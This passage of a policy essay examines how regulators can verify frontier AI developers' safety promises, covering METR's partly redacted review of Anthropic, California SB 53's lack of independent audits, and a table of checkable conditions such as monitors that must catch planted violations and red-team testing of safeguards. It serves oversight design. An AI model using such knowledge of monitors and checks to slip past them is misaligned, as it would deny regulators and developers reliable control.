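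Outsiders also couldn't see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR could state its conclusions and disclose that the company had removed material. That is much better than disclosing nothing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and, most persuasively, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. A bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority, and an AI regulator's inspectors would need the same legal protection. The auditors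 that six companies agreed at the White House to hire will lack that protection, as METR does.

A regulator that placed six resident inspectors at each of five frontier developers would need 30 people, which is most of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Inspectors also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

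### Verification under California's law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports California's decision in SB 53 to let developers design their own safety practices, because the companies hold most of the technical knowledge and officials need evidence before they can write better rules. But it says California must develop stronger outside assessment of frontier models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists decisions officials still face, including how detailed developers' safety frameworks must be and which incident reports to review first.

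Verification is the weakest part of SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its point fits the earlier classification. Journalists can test how a model behaves, but a broken security promise may stay hidden unless an employee reports it.

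Because the law holds developers to their own promises, it also gives them a reason to promise less and to be vague, since a vague promise is hard to break. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should first concentrate on producing and publishing much more evidence, which would also let other scientists judge the investigators.

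### Writing conditions that officials can check

Officials can make compliance easier to check by deciding, before they approve a model, what evidence would prove a breach and how they would get it. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Vague condition | Version that officials can check |
|---|---|
| The model resists misuse | Five hired testers fail to find a general way past the weapons safeguards in 200 hours of work, and fail again after each major update |
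| Customers get the approved model | The developer publishes the model's fingerprint and each month proves 300 answers that officials choose at random |
| Only vetted firms have access | The developer submits its customer list every month and rejects all 20 of the regulator's fake applications |
| The developer protects the weights | No more than 20 named employees can copy them, and hired attackers fail to steal a dummy file |
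| The developer monitors long sessions | The monitor catches at least 90 of 100 planted violations, with a new test for each new model |
| The developer reports serious incidents | It reports any unauthorised entry into an outside system within 72 hours of finding it, whether or not the entry caused harm |

Officials, not the developer, should choose which of the model's answers to check, and they should choose after the model has given them. A developer that knows in advance which answers it will have to prove came from the approved model can use that model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. Officials should likewise choose the cases used to test a safeguard, such as Fable 5's new classifier, after the safeguard is finished.

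A condition should set a failure rate only if someone can afford to measure it. Showing that fewer than one week-long session in a million fails would cost about $10 billion at the earlier price. The regulator could instead limit the damage from a failure by requiring the developer to block these sessions from outside networks, except for a short list of approved sites. Inspectors can check this restriction in a few days.

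Finally, the developer should have to keep the evidence and let officials see it. The European Commission can already demand the same access to a model that the developer's own staff have, but this access achieves little if the developer has deleted the logs. Missing records or a refused inspection should therefore count as a breach in itself, with a penalty at least as large as the penalty for any breach the records might have shown.
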